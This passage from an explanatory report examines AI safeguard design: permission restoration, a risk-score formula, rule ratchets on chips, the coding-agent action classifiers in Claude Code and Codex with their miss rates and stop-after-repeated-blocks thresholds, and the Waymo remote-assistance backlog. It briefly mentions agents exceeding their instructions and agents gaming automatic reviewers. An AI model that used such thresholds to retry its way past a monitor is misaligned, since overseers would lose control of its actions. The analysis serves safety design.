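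Other proposals restore permissions based on measurements. Under Shajari's proposal, an agent can regain authority when new evidence supports it, up to a ceiling set by a person. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing software unattended. An agent earns a level for a type of task by meeting a standard in tests, and drops back automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

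Restoring permissions automatically avoids a queue for human review, but it works only if a test can show that an agent is safe again. Such a test is more plausible for routine code than for a model that might help someone make a weapon. In Shajari's tests, all in simulated trading, permissions shrank and recovered as intended, but the tests did not establish that the method prevents harm.

Mehta's scheme, which eases safeguards across the industry when progress slows, also scores the individual models that developers use internally:

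Score = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. If its developer disconnects it from most other systems and R falls to 0.05, the score drops to 4 and the developer may need fewer audits. This loosening is reasonable because the model can now do less damage. Mehta also sets a minimum for R, so that a powerful model does not count as harmless just because it is isolated.

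However, A and R are measured against the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous, the first model's A falls to 0.4 and its score halves, although the model is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers relative scoring appropriate for a scheme about industry-wide risk, but such a drop in score is a poor reason to loosen controls on a particular model.

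Mehta's political argument for easing safeguards is stronger. Rules that visibly relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive political change than rules that only accumulate. The scheme makes sense if slower progress means less danger and officials can detect the slowdown within weeks or months.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the opposite kind of ratchet, in which the rules can only become more permissive. A secure processor on each chip would enforce limits on what the chip may compute. The simplest way to build the ratchet is to let owners refuse updates, since they would then install only the ones that gave them more freedom. Owners would not have to worry that a later update might impose abusive rules.

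The ratchet suits a world that starts out very cautious. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. Governments could ban all large computations on the new chips, then add exceptions for uses they know to be safe. The ratchet is a bad choice if the rules start out permissive, because nobody could tighten them when new evidence appeared. Nobody could force owners to install a security fix either. Better algorithms might also make computations below the original limit dangerous.

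Their basic proposal has the opposite default. The rules expire after, say, three months, and the chips lock down unless the governments in charge approve an update. One government could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others made concessions, so Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

### False alarms in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier checks risky actions instead. Turning on this mode also cancels some broad permissions users have granted, such as permission to run any command.

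The classifier has two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and the second is a closer check of whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real actions and on 52 cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 dangerous cases, the true rate of misses for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

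If each alarm ended the session, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would give an agent taking 200 harmless actions a 55% chance of being stopped. Anthropic's software instead tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it look for a safer way. It stops the agent and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. False alarms alone would take an average of 5,000 actions to reach 20, though they may come in clusters when an agent keeps trying similar things.

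OpenAI's Codex has a similar rule. OpenAI says it interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within a recent window, partly to stop agents from gaming the automatic reviewer. In both products, one alarm blocks one action, and the agent has to stop only if the alarms continue. This is close to the confirmation that Eide and Holt recommend for robots.

OpenAI reports that its reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. The remaining 1% includes justified refusals, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

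Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. In 1,053 trials, testers saw a clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The study supports a product that Anthropic sells, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the gap is very large.

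This is a problem for any design that relies on a person to loosen restrictions. If reviewers approve almost everything, their approval adds a delay but little safety. Auditing a suspended robot is a rarer and more deliberate task than answering 50 prompts, so the reviewers in *ARC-2* should do better, though they might not if false alarms sent them several robots a day.

### Waiting for approval

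When many AI systems need human help at the same time, requests can back up, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and knocked out traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

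More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Stopping was therefore not a safe state for these cars, and it might not be one for a robot holding a patient.

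A short surge can cause a long delay. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive eight. If a blackout raises that to 20 a minute for half an hour, 300 requests will be waiting when it ends. Once demand returns to normal, staff can reduce the queue by only two a minute, so it takes another two and a half hours to clear.

Waymo later told city supervisors that it had adjusted its driving software and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but it would not disclose how many remote operators it has for each car. Eide and Holt's permits would set a maximum wait for a human operator, but if a faulty software update caused all of a hospital's robots to lose permissions, the hospital could still need more operators than it had.
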